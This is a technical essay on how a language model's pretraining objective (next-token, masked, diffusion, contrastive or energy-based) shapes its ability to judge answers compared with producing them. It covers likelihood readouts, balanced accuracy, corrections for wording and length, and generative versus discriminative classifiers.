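# How the pretraining objective shapes a model's ability to evaluate rather than produce

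## Judging, producing and the main ways of pretraining a model

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to sequences of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Developers build such a model in stages. The first and largest stage, pretraining, fits the network to a huge collection of text. Most models are pretrained to predict each token from the tokens before it. People then also use these models as judges, to grade answers or to score the outputs on which another model trains, although pretraining doesn't explicitly train them to judge. It is an open question whether this kind of pretraining leaves models worse at judging than at producing, and whether another kind would make better judges.

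### Four operations on one answer

Suppose someone asks a model who the first president of the United States was, and it answers "George Washington". The person then pastes the question and answer back in and asks whether the answer is right, and the model writes "True". There are four different computations to run on that answer, although the exchange looks like one ability used twice. The phrase "the model's judgment" can mean any of three of these computations.

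Sampling produces the answer. Given the question, the network assigns a probability to every possible next token. A random draw from these probabilities picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats until the draw picks an end marker.

Computing the probability of a given answer uses the same network without drawing anything. One supplies the answer $y$ to the question $x$ and adds up the log-probabilities of its tokens:

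$$\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{i}\log p(y_i\mid x,y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens of the answer before the $i$-th. The result depends on wording as well as on truth. "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" are both correct and have to share the probability between them, as Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, point out.

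A written verdict needs a new prompt containing the question, the proposed answer and a request to call the answer true or false. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic sampled answers from a model, then measured the probability the same model gave to "True", which they called P(True). It equals $\sigma(\ell_{\text{True}}-\ell_{\text{False}})$, where the two $\ell$ are the network's raw scores for the two words and $\sigma$ maps their difference to a value between 0 and 1. The model has no marker for which tokens it wrote itself, but Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to rate their own samples as more plausible.

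The last operation alters the network by adding a small output layer. This layer takes the vector $h$ that the network computes for the whole text and returns one number, $s(x,y)=w^{\top}h(x,y)+b$. A developer trains it on labelled examples. Many reward models, which score outputs so that another model can train on the scores, work like this. Kadavath and colleagues used such a layer to estimate, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly.

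Likelihood, written verdict and added layer are three ways of reading a judgment from a model, and these readouts can disagree badly. In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) had five small open models answer multiple-choice questions and compared two signals of whether the chosen option was right. One was the option's probability, averaged over its tokens and set against the other options. The other was the model's verdict, P(True). The measure was AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is guessing. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, Qwen-7B reached 0.555 by probability and 0.886 by verdict. On TruthfulQA, which is built around popular misconceptions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B reached 0.614 by probability and 0.494 by verdict. Probability alone would therefore wrongly suggest that Qwen-7B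 can hardly judge its science answers. Results also depend on how likelihood is computed. On TruthfulQA, Phalod often got a stronger signal by summing the log-probabilities than from the verdict.

### Five training objectives

An objective is a loss, which is a number computed from the network's outputs on training examples. Training lowers this number. Dai and Du (2026) write the five objectives below in one notation in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, which makes the differences easy to see. Let $x_1,\dots,x_d$ be the tokens of a training text and $\theta$ the weights of the network.

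Next-token training penalises the network for giving low probability to the token that actually comes next:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{next}}=-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid x_{<i})$$

In a left-to-right language model, the losses on each token sum to exactly the negative log-probability of the text. A causal mask lets each position draw only on earlier positions, so the network can compute every term in a single pass. After training, finding the probability of a given answer therefore takes little computation. Sampling is exact and takes one pass per token.

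Masked training hides a set $M$ of tokens and penalises the network for failing to restore them from the damaged text $\tilde x$, with both sides in view:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{mask}}=-\sum_{j\in M}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid\tilde x)$$

BERT, the best-known masked language model, was trained to predict a selected set of about 15% of the tokens. These predictions do not combine into a probability for the whole text, and they give no direct way to generate text. People instead keep BERT's internal vector and attach a new layer to it for scoring or classifying. BERT's training input also contained a little false material, because some of the selected tokens were replaced with random words instead of a mask marker. These words were not flagged as false, and the network had to predict the original words there too.

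A diffusion language model extends this to every level of damage. For each text, training draws a level $t$ between 0 and 1 and masks each token with probability $t$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{diff}}=-\mathbb E_{t,M_t}\Big[\frac1t\sum_{j\in M_t}\log p_\theta(x_j\mid x_t)\Big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the text at level $t$ and $M_t$ the set of masked positions. Averaged over all levels, the loss is an upper bound on the negative log-probability of the text. The model can generate text by starting with only masks and filling them in over several steps. Scoring a given answer takes much more computation than with a next-token model, which needs one pass. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, trained LLaDA, a model of this type with 8 billion parameters. With the loss in the form above, they needed over 1,000 random maskings of an answer for a stable estimate of its likelihood,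 and with a different form they needed 128. *LLaDA 1.5* (2025) trains that model further on preferences between answers. Every extra masking per answer enlarges the training batch, so the likelihood estimate has to stay rough.

*Diffusion Language Models* (Bertolani, Bucciarelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes masking from uniform corruption, which replaces tokens with random words from the vocabulary. A model trained with uniform corruption has to identify which words in its input are wrong. This is closer to judging than filling in blanks is, though most recent diffusion models use masks because they have generally performed better.

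Contrastive training gives the network one true partner $y_0$ for an input $x$ and several false ones, and penalises it when the true partner does not stand out:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{con}}=-\log\frac{\exp s_\theta(x,y_0)}{\sum_{k=0}^{K}\exp s_\theta(x,y_k)}$$

This is a form of noise-contrastive estimation, which trains a model to tell data from noise. The false partners are usually the other items in the same batch, such as the captions of other pictures. Each is a good caption that is wrong only for this picture. Dai and Du note that if the false partners are too easy to tell apart from the true one, the model succeeds without learning much. The trained model can score a pair in one pass but cannot produce text.

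An energy-based model gives each whole output a single number, its energy, with low energy for plausible outputs:

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(-E_\theta(x,y))}{Z_\theta(x)}$$

The normaliser $Z_\theta(x)$ sums over every possible output. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 20 tokens that is about $10^{94}$ terms, so nobody computes it. Maximum-likelihood training gets around it by following the gradient

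$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal L_{\text{energy}}=\mathbb E_{\text{data}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta]-\mathbb E_{\text{model}}[\nabla_\theta E_\theta]$$

which lowers the energy of real examples and raises the energy of samples from the model itself. The negative examples are thus whatever the model currently finds plausible, including outputs that happen to be fine. Comparing two candidate answers to the same question is cheap, since $Z_\theta(x)$ cancels. Sampling is slow and only approximate.

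| Training | Input | Penalty for | Anything false in the input? | Cheap afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The tokens so far | Low probability of the real next token | Nothing added | Sampling; probability of a given answer |
| Masked | Text with gaps, both sides in view | Low probability of the hidden tokens | A few random words in BERT, unmarked | Score from an added layer |
| Diffusion | Text at every level of damage | Low probability of the original tokens | Only with uniform corruption, unmarked | Sampling in several steps |
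| Contrastive | A true pair and false pairs | A false pair scoring close to or above the true one | Yes, treated as false | Score for a pair |
| Energy-based | Real outputs and the model's own samples | High energy on real outputs, low energy on samples | Yes, treated as false | Unnormalised score |

The phrase "nothing added" calls for caution because any large text collection contains many false statements, and next-token training raises their probability too. The last column leaves out written verdicts because a verdict is a short piece of sampled text. A next-token or diffusion model can write one with little computation, but that doesn't mean the verdict is good.

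Energy-based and next-token models can, in principle, represent the same judgments. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, prove that every energy-based model over answers of limited length has a next-token counterpart that gives every answer the same probability, and vice versa. The proof treats both models as arbitrary functions, without the limits of an actual network. If the pretraining objective affects judgment, it must therefore do so through what a finite network learns from finite data.

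### Accuracy without skill

Let a model answer 100 questions and get 80 right, then let it judge its own answers. If it accepts all of them, it is correct 80 times out of 100, and it has told nobody anything. Balanced accuracy exposes this. It averages the share of right answers that the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced accuracy}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{right answers accepted}}{\text{all right answers}}+\frac{\text{wrong answers rejected}}{\text{all wrong answers}}\right)$$

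The judge that accepts everything has a balanced accuracy of (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%, the same as flipping a coin. A judge that accepts 64 of the 80 right answers and rejects 16 of the 20 wrong ones is also correct 80 times out of 100, but its balanced accuracy is 80%.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, argue for using balanced accuracy whenever a language model grades other models. In one of their cases, 8.3% of the responses broke a rule. Judge A caught 76% of the violations and cleared 85% of the other responses, while judge B caught 57% and cleared 92%. B has the higher plain accuracy (90% to 85%) because most responses are clean, but A has the higher balanced accuracy (81% to 75%). The paper also shows that if two models' true rates of positive cases differ by $\Delta x$, a judge will on average report a difference of $(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,\Delta x$, where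 TPR is the share of positive cases it labels positive and FPR is the share of negative cases it labels positive. A judge that labels every case positive has a TPR and FPR of 1, so it reports no difference between any two models.

The imbalance also matters in training. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trains a model to check its own answers. Because these are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, each batch contains equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

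### A test, and four possible causes

An experiment could settle whether next-token training hurts a model's judgment. Researchers could train two networks of the same size on the same text with the same amount of computation, one to predict the next token and the other with a different objective. They would then measure how often each network produces a correct answer and, using balanced accuracy, how well it judges answers it is given. A network that is worse at both tasks is just weaker overall, so if next-token training hurts judgment in particular, the next-token network should judge worse than the other when both produce correct answers at the same rate.

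Results on the generation-verification gap can be misread because papers define the gap differently. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) counts a positive gap when a model picks out correct solutions more accurately than it produces them in one try. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) defines the gap as the share of questions with at least one correct answer among K samples, minus the share for which the verifier selects a correct one. A large gap is a good sign for the judge under the first definition but a bad sign under the second, where it means the verifier often fails to select a correct answer when the samples contain one.

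How well a model judges answers also depends on who produced them. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave six models the same pool of wrong answers to questions about medical images, with the source hidden. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when it had produced that answer itself, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and for errors that all the models tended to accept. Two networks that each grade their own answers are therefore tested on different material, so both should also grade a common set.

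Published models with different pretraining objectives usually differ in other ways too. The 8-billion-parameter version of LLaDA, a diffusion model, trained on 2.3 trillion tokens, while Llama 3, the next-token model it is usually compared with, trained on 15 trillion. Dream, another diffusion model in the survey by Bertolani and colleagues, started from the weights of a next-token model. So when a model judges poorly, the possible causes include the loss, the data, the direction of attention (whether each position draws only on earlier text or on both sides), and the readout.

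Phalod's results isolate the effect of the readout, since both signals came from the same weights. The data alone can also produce a gap between judging and producing. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts, using the same kind of training throughout, and found that they were better at judging a fact than producing it only when their exposure to it fell within a certain range.

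Loss and attention direction are harder to separate because they usually change together. Nie and colleagues trained a diffusion model and a next-token model, each with about 1.5 billion parameters, on the same data and with the same layer sizes, and compared them on six standard benchmarks. But the diffusion model has no causal mask, so even this pair differs in both loss and attention direction.

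The cleanest attempt to separate the effect of the training loss from that of attention direction comes from particle physics. *Enhancing next token prediction based pre-training for jet foundation models* (2025) pretrained networks on jets, the sprays of particles that colliders produce, and then had them classify jets. Masked training with attention in both directions gave better classifiers than next-token training, but masked training with causal attention did only about as well as next-token training. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the direction of attention and little from the masked loss alone. Classifying jets is quite different from judging a written answer, but the same comparison could be run on text. It still couldn't include plain next-token training with attention in both directions, because the input would already contain the token to predict.

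## What a model's probability for an answer measures

A next-token model can compute the exact probability of any text, so it seems to contain a judge already: of two answers, simply prefer the more probable one. The training loss determines what that probability measures. Let $q(y\mid x)$ be how often text $y$ follows text $x$ in the kind of writing that the training data come from. The average loss on the continuation is then

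$$\mathbb E_{y\sim q}[-\log p(y\mid x)]=H(q)+\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(q)$ doesn't depend on the model, and the divergence $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is zero only when $p$ equals $q$. A perfectly trained model would therefore give each answer the probability that people write it in that context, and whether the answer is true would matter only as far as it affects what people write.

It does affect that a good deal. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, turn a model into a judge by calling a text valid when its probability exceeds $1/|E|$, where $E$ is the set of plausible but wrong texts. They test this judge on an even mix of valid texts and errors drawn at random from $E$, and prove that

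$$\text{error rate in generating}\;\ge\;2\cdot\text{error rate in judging}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

Here $V$ is the set of valid texts, and $\delta$ is the gap between the total probability that the model and the training distribution assign to texts above the threshold. Both correction terms are small when wrong texts far outnumber valid ones and the model is well calibrated. A model that writes errors 10% of the time can then misjudge at most about 5% of the mix. But the proof assumes that the training text has no errors and that the wrong texts are picked at random. In practice, most of the wrong answers a model has to judge were written by people or models, and those tend to have high probability.

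Suppose someone asks a model for the capital of Australia, and it gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.38, "Canberra" 0.30 and "the city of Canberra" 0.12. The most probable string is wrong. This error could have several causes, which require different corrections.

### Common errors in the corpus

"Sydney" may get the highest probability because many people believe it is the capital, or only because text about Australia mentions Sydney so often. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) formalises the second explanation. It treats how often two things occur together as a prior, which can bias a model towards a common pairing even when the prompt favours a rarer one. Asking for a written verdict may not avoid the problem, since *On Fact and Frequency* (2025) reports that a statement's frequency correlates with models' tendency to classify it as not false.

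A model's probability for an answer can depend on more than how often the answer appeared in training. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on maths problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The score was the correct solution's share of the total probability the model gave to it and to every wrong solution the error generator could have produced. A model that only reproduced frequencies would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, while smaller ones showed no preference for the correct solutions. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the 86-million-parameter model scored 48.8%, and it fell below 50% mostly because the wrong solutions were slightly shorter.

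So next-token training can favour the truth over errors that have no pattern, but it mostly did not favour the truth over consistent errors. One exception was a false rule that corrupted only the first multiplication in a problem. This rule lost some probability, and Krestnikov can't fully explain why. Popular misconceptions are probably closer to the consistent rule than to random errors, because many people make the same mistake. If so, the probabilities don't show that they are mistakes, and the corrections below can't be relied on to remove them.

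The more common test compares the probability of the correct solution with that of a single wrong one. In the random-error condition, the correct solution had the higher probability in 87.4% of comparisons. This greatly overstates the model's preference for correct solutions, because random errors take many forms and the probability of a wrong solution is divided among them.

### Probability split between wordings

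Splitting made the correct answer look better in that test, but it can just as easily make a correct answer look worse. In the invented example, Canberra's two wordings add up to 0.42, more than the 0.38 for "Sydney".

Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition* (a surface form is a particular wording). One of their questions asks what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The right option is "whirlpool bath", but "bathtub" is a much more natural thing to write, so it takes probability away from the right answer even though it isn't among the options. GPT-3 also gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but gave "Canada" the higher probability when the other option was "U.S. of A."

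Summing over wordings requires finding them all and telling which mean the same. The wordings of wrong answers have to be summed too, since another 0.05 on "Sydney, New South Wales" would make Sydney the most probable answer again, at 0.43. Nobody can list every wording, but sampling gives an estimate. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning, often with the help of another language model. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

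In models with only pretraining, this confidence closely matched accuracy when the answers were short or a single sentence. For example, on questions where the largest group held about 70% of the samples, that group's answer was right about 70% of the time. This held for models from 0.5 billion to about 70 billion parameters.

Nakkiran and colleagues trace this to the training loss. Suppose a model is 70% confident on some questions but right on only 60% of them. Lowering the probability of every wording of its preferred answer would reduce the loss, so training should already have done it. They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no such change would reduce the loss. They assume that training finds these improvements, which is plausible only if the network can predict from the question how its answers will be distributed. When the models reasoned at length before answering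 maths questions, they couldn't easily make this prediction, and they were no longer well calibrated. Further training on preferences also made calibration worse.

This is some of the best evidence that next-token training produces useful judgment as a by-product. But a calibrated model can still be wrong often. Confidence of 42% in Canberra would be perfectly calibrated if answers given that confidence were right 42% of the time.

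Competition between wordings also matters less than one might think. Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, point out that it cannot change the chosen option if

$$1-\sum_{\ell}p(\ell\mid x)\;<\;p(\ell_1\mid x)-p(\ell_2\mid x)$$

where the sum runs over the listed options and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the two most probable. With "Sydney" and "Canberra" as the options, the left side is 0.32 and the right side 0.08, so competition could change the choice, as it does here. For instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, listing the options in the prompt and adding two worked examples left at most 5% of questions where it could. But some models with only next-token training became less accurate when the prompt listed the options, even though more of their probability then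 fell on those options.

*From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) instead proposes adjusting each token's probability for the number of acceptable continuations at that point, so that a token is no longer penalised for having many good alternatives. A token is acceptable if it fits the context according to the model, so "Sydney" would pass easily.

### Baseline frequency

Holtzman and colleagues avoid listing wordings by dividing an answer's probability by the probability it has without the question:

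$$\text{score}(y)=\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x_{\text{neutral}})}$$

The neutral context is a short stub such as "the answer is:". Suppose that after this stub "Sydney" has a probability of 0.08 and "Canberra" 0.01. The scores are then 0.38/0.08 = 4.75 for Sydney and 0.30/0.01 = 30 for Canberra. The question has made "Canberra" far more likely than it was, while much of the probability of "Sydney" was there anyway. (Implicit reward models, which score an answer by how much more probable it is under one model than under another, rely on a similar ratio.)

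The correction assumes that a string's probability without the question has no bearing on whether it is correct. It raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 33.2% to 58.0% on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, but lowered it from 73.5% to 63.3% on the easy part of ARC, another set of science questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that the right answers to these ARC questions are often stock phrases, so their general frequency was a useful clue.

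It is less clear that the gains come from removing competition between wordings. Holtzman and colleagues tested this by reversing questions about causes and effects, so that the options came first and the model scored the same string after each. Wordings can't compete when there is only one string to score, so if the explanation is right, raw probability should do about as well on the reversed questions as the ratio did on the originals. For the largest model, raw probability got 83.6% on the reversed questions and 85.2% on the originals, where the ratio got 89.2%. Reversing the questions improved raw probability's accuracy at only four of the eight model sizes, which is weak support for the explanation.

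Division also creates a new bias against answers that are right for many different questions, since, as Wiegreffe and colleagues note, those have a high baseline. It also favours rare strings. If "Wagga Wagga", an inland Australian city, had a probability of 0.002 after the question and 0.00005 after the stub, it would score 40, higher than Canberra. Estimates for rare strings are also unreliable, and a small error in the denominator changes the score a lot. The correction generally lowered the accuracy of the two strongest models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, both instruction-tuned. They recommend it only for models without instruction tuning, and with prompts that leave out the options.

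### Length

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than 1, so raw probability favours short answers. The usual fix is to divide the log-probability by the number of tokens, which assumes that length is unrelated to correctness and that every token counts equally.

Both assumptions can fail. If each word in the invented example is one token, "Canberra" scores $\ln 0.30=-1.20$ and "the city of Canberra" scores $(\ln 0.12)/4=-0.53$. But "the city of Melbourne", with a probability of only 0.03, would score −0.88, ahead of plain "Canberra", because padding an answer with predictable words raises its average. Length can also help indicate whether an answer is correct. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports that longer solutions go wrong more often, in which case dividing by length discards information.

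Averaging therefore has mixed results. With the largest GPT-3 model, it raised accuracy from 57.6% to 77.2% on HellaSwag, where the task is to pick a plausible continuation of a passage, but lowered accuracy from 73.5% to 67.0% on the easy ARC questions. Holtzman and colleagues suggest that averaging works, when it does, because tokenisers tend to produce tokens of roughly equal frequency, so the number of tokens is a crude estimate of how rare a string is. Averaging would then be a rough form of the baseline correction.

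Averaging over a long answer can hide a single wrong token. If the model gives one wrong token in a 1,000-token solution a probability of 0.001, that token adds 6.9 to the total negative log-probability but only 0.007 to the average. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a broad class of transformers. If such a model copies one long string of bits with near certainty, there is another string that it copies wrongly, even though the correct copy has an average negative log-probability close to zero. The proof changes one bit in the long string. This barely affects the network's output, so the model still copies the old bit, and that one error adds little to the average over the whole string.

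### Likelihood on unfamiliar data

Researchers working on image models met the limits of likelihood earlier. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, showed that likelihood and the quality of samples can come apart completely. Take a good model $p$ and a source of pure noise $q$, and mix them:

$$\log\,[0.01\,p(x)+0.99\,q(x)]\;\ge\;\log p(x)-\log 100$$

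The mixture produces noise 99% of the time, but its log-likelihood is at most 4.61 nats lower than that of $p$. This is a small gap, since good and bad models of small colour images can differ by thousands. The mixture also classifies images almost as well as $p$ does, because the noise component assigns negligible probability to any real image. A model can therefore evaluate images well even when almost all its samples are noise. Conversely, a model that only stores and reproduces its training images gives convincing samples but a poor likelihood for new images.

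Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, found that a model can assign higher likelihood to a kind of image absent from its training data than to new images of the kind it was trained on. They trained a model on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured how many bits it needed per dimension of an image, where fewer bits mean higher likelihood. It needed 3.464 for new CIFAR-10 photographs but only 2.389 for pictures of house numbers. PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel much as a language model predicts tokens, also gave the house numbers higher likelihood. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give the photographs higher likelihood. Nalisnick and colleagues attribute the difference largely to the statistics of the two collections, particularly how much their pixel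 values vary.

Correcting for a baseline helps here too, but only if the baseline is suitable. *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) reports tests of a method that compares an image's likelihood with its likelihood under a second model trained on altered images. The AUROC for telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 photographs ranged from 0.050, which means the score ranked the two kinds of image almost entirely in the wrong order, to 0.947, depending on the kind of alteration.

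Veličković and colleagues found a similar weakness in a transformer trained to say whether a string of up to 16 bits contains an odd number of ones. They saved the model at many points during training. On strings of familiar length, the versions with better likelihood were also more accurate, with a correlation of −0.94 between average negative log-probability and accuracy. On 128-bit strings the correlation was positive, and the most accurate version had one of the worst likelihoods because it was very confident even when it was wrong. This experiment used likelihood to compare models rather than answers. Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models* that likelihood has limits even for comparing models, since likelihood on a finite sample cannot reliably rank them by their true average loss when a few rare texts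 may determine that loss.

### Across questions and within one question

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the likelihood of responses with their correctness on six datasets, using models from the Qwen and Olmo families. Across the questions in a dataset, more probable responses were usually more likely to be correct. This link was strongest on MATH500, which contains competition maths problems. On IFEval, which tests whether a response follows instructions such as a required format, the link was negative for models that had only been pretrained.

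A judge usually has to choose between several responses to the same question, which is a harder test of likelihood than comparing answers across questions. Zenn and Geiping drew 32 responses to each question and found that the correlation between likelihood and correctness averaged about zero on every dataset except MATH500. Much of the signal across questions may therefore reflect difficulty, since easy questions tend to get answers that are both confident and correct. The correlation was also stronger where the model was more accurate, so likelihood is least informative on hard questions, where people most need a judge.

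This fits with the good calibration Nakkiran and colleagues found, because they measured the total probability of all responses with the same meaning, not the probability of a single response. In a majority vote over sampled answers, each answer's share of the votes estimates the same total. Zenn and Geiping found that weighting each vote by the probability of the response often made the result worse. Sampling already draws likely responses more often, so weighting counts their probability twice and again favours answers that can be worded in only a few ways.

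An answer's likelihood can be a poor measure of its correctness even when the network has computed a more useful signal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* examined networks that run the same layers repeatedly, using small classifiers on their internal vectors from early in the reasoning. The vectors added little to comparisons across questions once the classifier also had each question's difficulty, but they still helped separate right from wrong answers to the same question. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, likewise found that token probabilities, internal vectors and attention patterns carry partly different information about correctness. Combining them helped most on data unlike the classifier's training data, where each signal alone was weakest.

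## Generative and discriminative classifiers

Statisticians have long compared two ways of learning to classify, and one of them works by learning to model the inputs. A classifier takes an input $x$, such as an online comment, and picks a label $y$, such as "toxic" or "harmless". A discriminative classifier learns $p(y\mid x)$ directly. A generative classifier learns what inputs with each label look like, $p(x\mid y)$, and how common each label is, $p(y)$. It then classifies by Bayes' rule:

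$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{p(x\mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{y'}p(x\mid y')\,p(y')}$$

The denominator is the same for every label, so the classifier picks the label with the largest $p(x\mid y)\,p(y)$. The usual objection to this approach is that modelling whole inputs is much harder than telling two labels apart. There is a similar worry about using next-token models as judges, because they learn to model all of the text and judging needs only a small part of that.

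### A next-token model as a classifier

A next-token model becomes a generative classifier if the label comes first. The developer starts each training text with a special token for its label, so every later prediction can depend on the label:

$$\log p(x\mid y)=\sum_i\log p(x_i\mid x_{<i},y)$$

To classify a new text, a generative classifier computes the text's log-probability under each label and adds $\log p(y)$. Suppose a comment has a log-probability of −212.4 after the "toxic" token and −214.0 after the "harmless" token. The difference of 1.6 makes the comment about five times as likely under "toxic". If only 10% of comments are toxic, the odds that this one is toxic are 5 × 1/9, or about 0.55, which is a probability of about 35%.

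If the label instead comes after the text, the same next-token loss splits into $-\log p(x)$ for the text and $-\log p(y\mid x)$ for the label, and the second term is what a discriminative classifier minimises. So next-token training can produce either kind of classifier, depending on whether the label comes before or after the text. A perfect model would give the same answer in both orders, because $p(x)\,p(y\mid x)=p(y)\,p(x\mid y)$, but a finite network trained on finite data may not.

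Pretrained language models can also classify text using either the probability of the label given the text or the probability of the text given the label. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) compared the two methods in *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*. The second was significantly more accurate when the model had only a few labelled examples, mainly because its results varied less and its worst results were better. The researchers recommend it when training examples are few, when some labels are much rarer than others, or when new labels may be added later.

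The weakness of putting the label first is that the label hardly affects the loss. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (2019) makes this point about images. With $C$ possible labels, knowing the label saves at most $\log_2 C$ bits (one bit for two labels), while encoding the whole image takes vastly more. A model could therefore ignore the label and still have nearly the best possible loss, although it would classify at chance.

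### The two regimes

The classic comparison is Ng and Jordan's *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (2001), which studies pairs of classifiers from the same model family that differ only in what training optimises. The main pair is naive Bayes and logistic regression.

Take inputs with $n$ yes-or-no features, such as whether each of $n$ words appears in a text. Naive Bayes assumes that the features are independent once the label is known. Training is then just counting: $p(x_i=1\mid y)$ is the share of training examples with label $y$ that have feature $i$, usually with a little smoothing. The classifier picks label 1 over label 0 when

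$$\ell(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x_i\mid y=1)}{p(x_i\mid y=0)}+\log\frac{p(y=1)}{p(y=0)}$$

is positive. Each feature adds one fixed amount if it is present and another if it is absent, so $\ell$ is a linear function of the features. Logistic regression uses a linear function too, $\beta^{\top}x+\theta$, but chooses the weights to predict the labels well.

With unlimited data, the error of logistic regression is at most that of naive Bayes. Both converge to a linear classifier, but only logistic regression is guaranteed to converge to the best one. Logistic regression here means the version Ng and Jordan analyse, which directly minimises the number of training errors.

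Naive Bayes can do worse than logistic regression when its independence assumption is wrong. Suppose both labels are equally common and a feature is three times as likely under label 1. Seeing the feature gives odds of 3 to 1 for label 1, or a probability of 0.75. If the data also contain an exact copy of the feature, the copy adds no information, but naive Bayes multiplies the ratios and gets odds of 9 to 1, or 0.90. Suppose another, independent feature favours label 0 by 5 to 1. The true odds for label 1 are then 3 to 5, or 0.375, but naive Bayes gets 9 to 5, or 0.64, and picks the wrong label. Logistic regression can avoid this error by dividing the weight between the two copies.

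Naive Bayes has the advantage in speed. Logistic regression needs a number of examples roughly proportional to $n$ to get close to its final error, while naive Bayes may need only a number proportional to $\log n$. This is because each parameter of naive Bayes is a simple proportion. If at least a share $\gamma$ of the $m$ examples has each label, the chance that a given proportion is off by more than $\epsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2\gamma m}$. There are $2n$ such proportions, so the chance that any of them is off is at most $4ne^{-2\epsilon^2\gamma m}$. To keep this below $\delta$, it is enough to have

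$$m=\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2\gamma}\ln\frac{4n}{\delta}$$

Going from a thousand features to a million less than doubles this number.

But accurate parameters don't guarantee accurate predictions, since $n$ small errors can add up and change the sign of $\ell(x)$ when it is close to zero. Ng and Jordan therefore also assume that $\ell(x)$ is usually far from zero. This holds, for example, if a fixed share of the features carries information about the label and the features really are independent given the label.

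Together the two results predict that naive Bayes should do better with few examples, because it is already near its final error, and that logistic regression should catch up and often overtake it as the number of examples grows. Ng and Jordan tested this on 15 small datasets, averaging over 1,000 random train-test splits of each, and mostly found this pattern. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mainly on datasets that were probably too small for it to do so.

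In *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) proved that the contrast between $\log n$ and $n$ also holds for more than two labels and for the loss people use in practice to train logistic regression. They also trained both classifiers on the internal vectors of pretrained image models. Naive Bayes always approached its final error faster, but the two regimes appeared only when the image model's pretraining had used labels. A 2008 comment by Xue and Titterington challenged the original findings on empirical and theoretical grounds.

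The speed comes from the independence assumption, not from modelling the inputs. Ng and Jordan point out that a generative classifier which also estimates how all the features vary together can't learn much faster than logistic regression. A transformer assumes no independence between tokens, so the $\log n$ result doesn't apply to it, but it also doesn't have to count copies twice. Once the first copy appears, a well-trained model gives the second a probability of nearly 1 under both labels, so the second adds almost nothing to the score.

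### Transformers on text classification

Kasa, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Generative or Discriminative?*, repeated the comparison with transformers. They trained five kinds of classifier from scratch on nine text datasets covering sentiment, emotions, news topics and hate speech. They varied the number of labelled texts from 128 to the full dataset and used networks of 1, 6 and 12 layers. With three random seeds, this came to 2,835 runs.

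The discriminative classifier was an encoder (a transformer with attention in both directions) with an added output layer for the label. Two others were next-token models, one with the label before the text and one with the label after it. The remaining two, one using masked training and the other diffusion, were trained on texts that ended in "The label is" and the label, and they classified a new text by filling in the missing label. Kasa and colleagues call these two "pseudo-generative" because neither computes $p(x\mid y)$. They compared the classifiers by F1 score, which combines the share of a label's cases that a classifier finds with how often it is right when it assigns that label.

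| Layers | Few labelled texts | All labelled texts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All close to chance | Discriminative encoder best |
| 6 | Diffusion best | Encoder ahead of diffusion |
| 12 | Next-token (label first) and diffusion ahead of the encoder | Masked best on all nine datasets |

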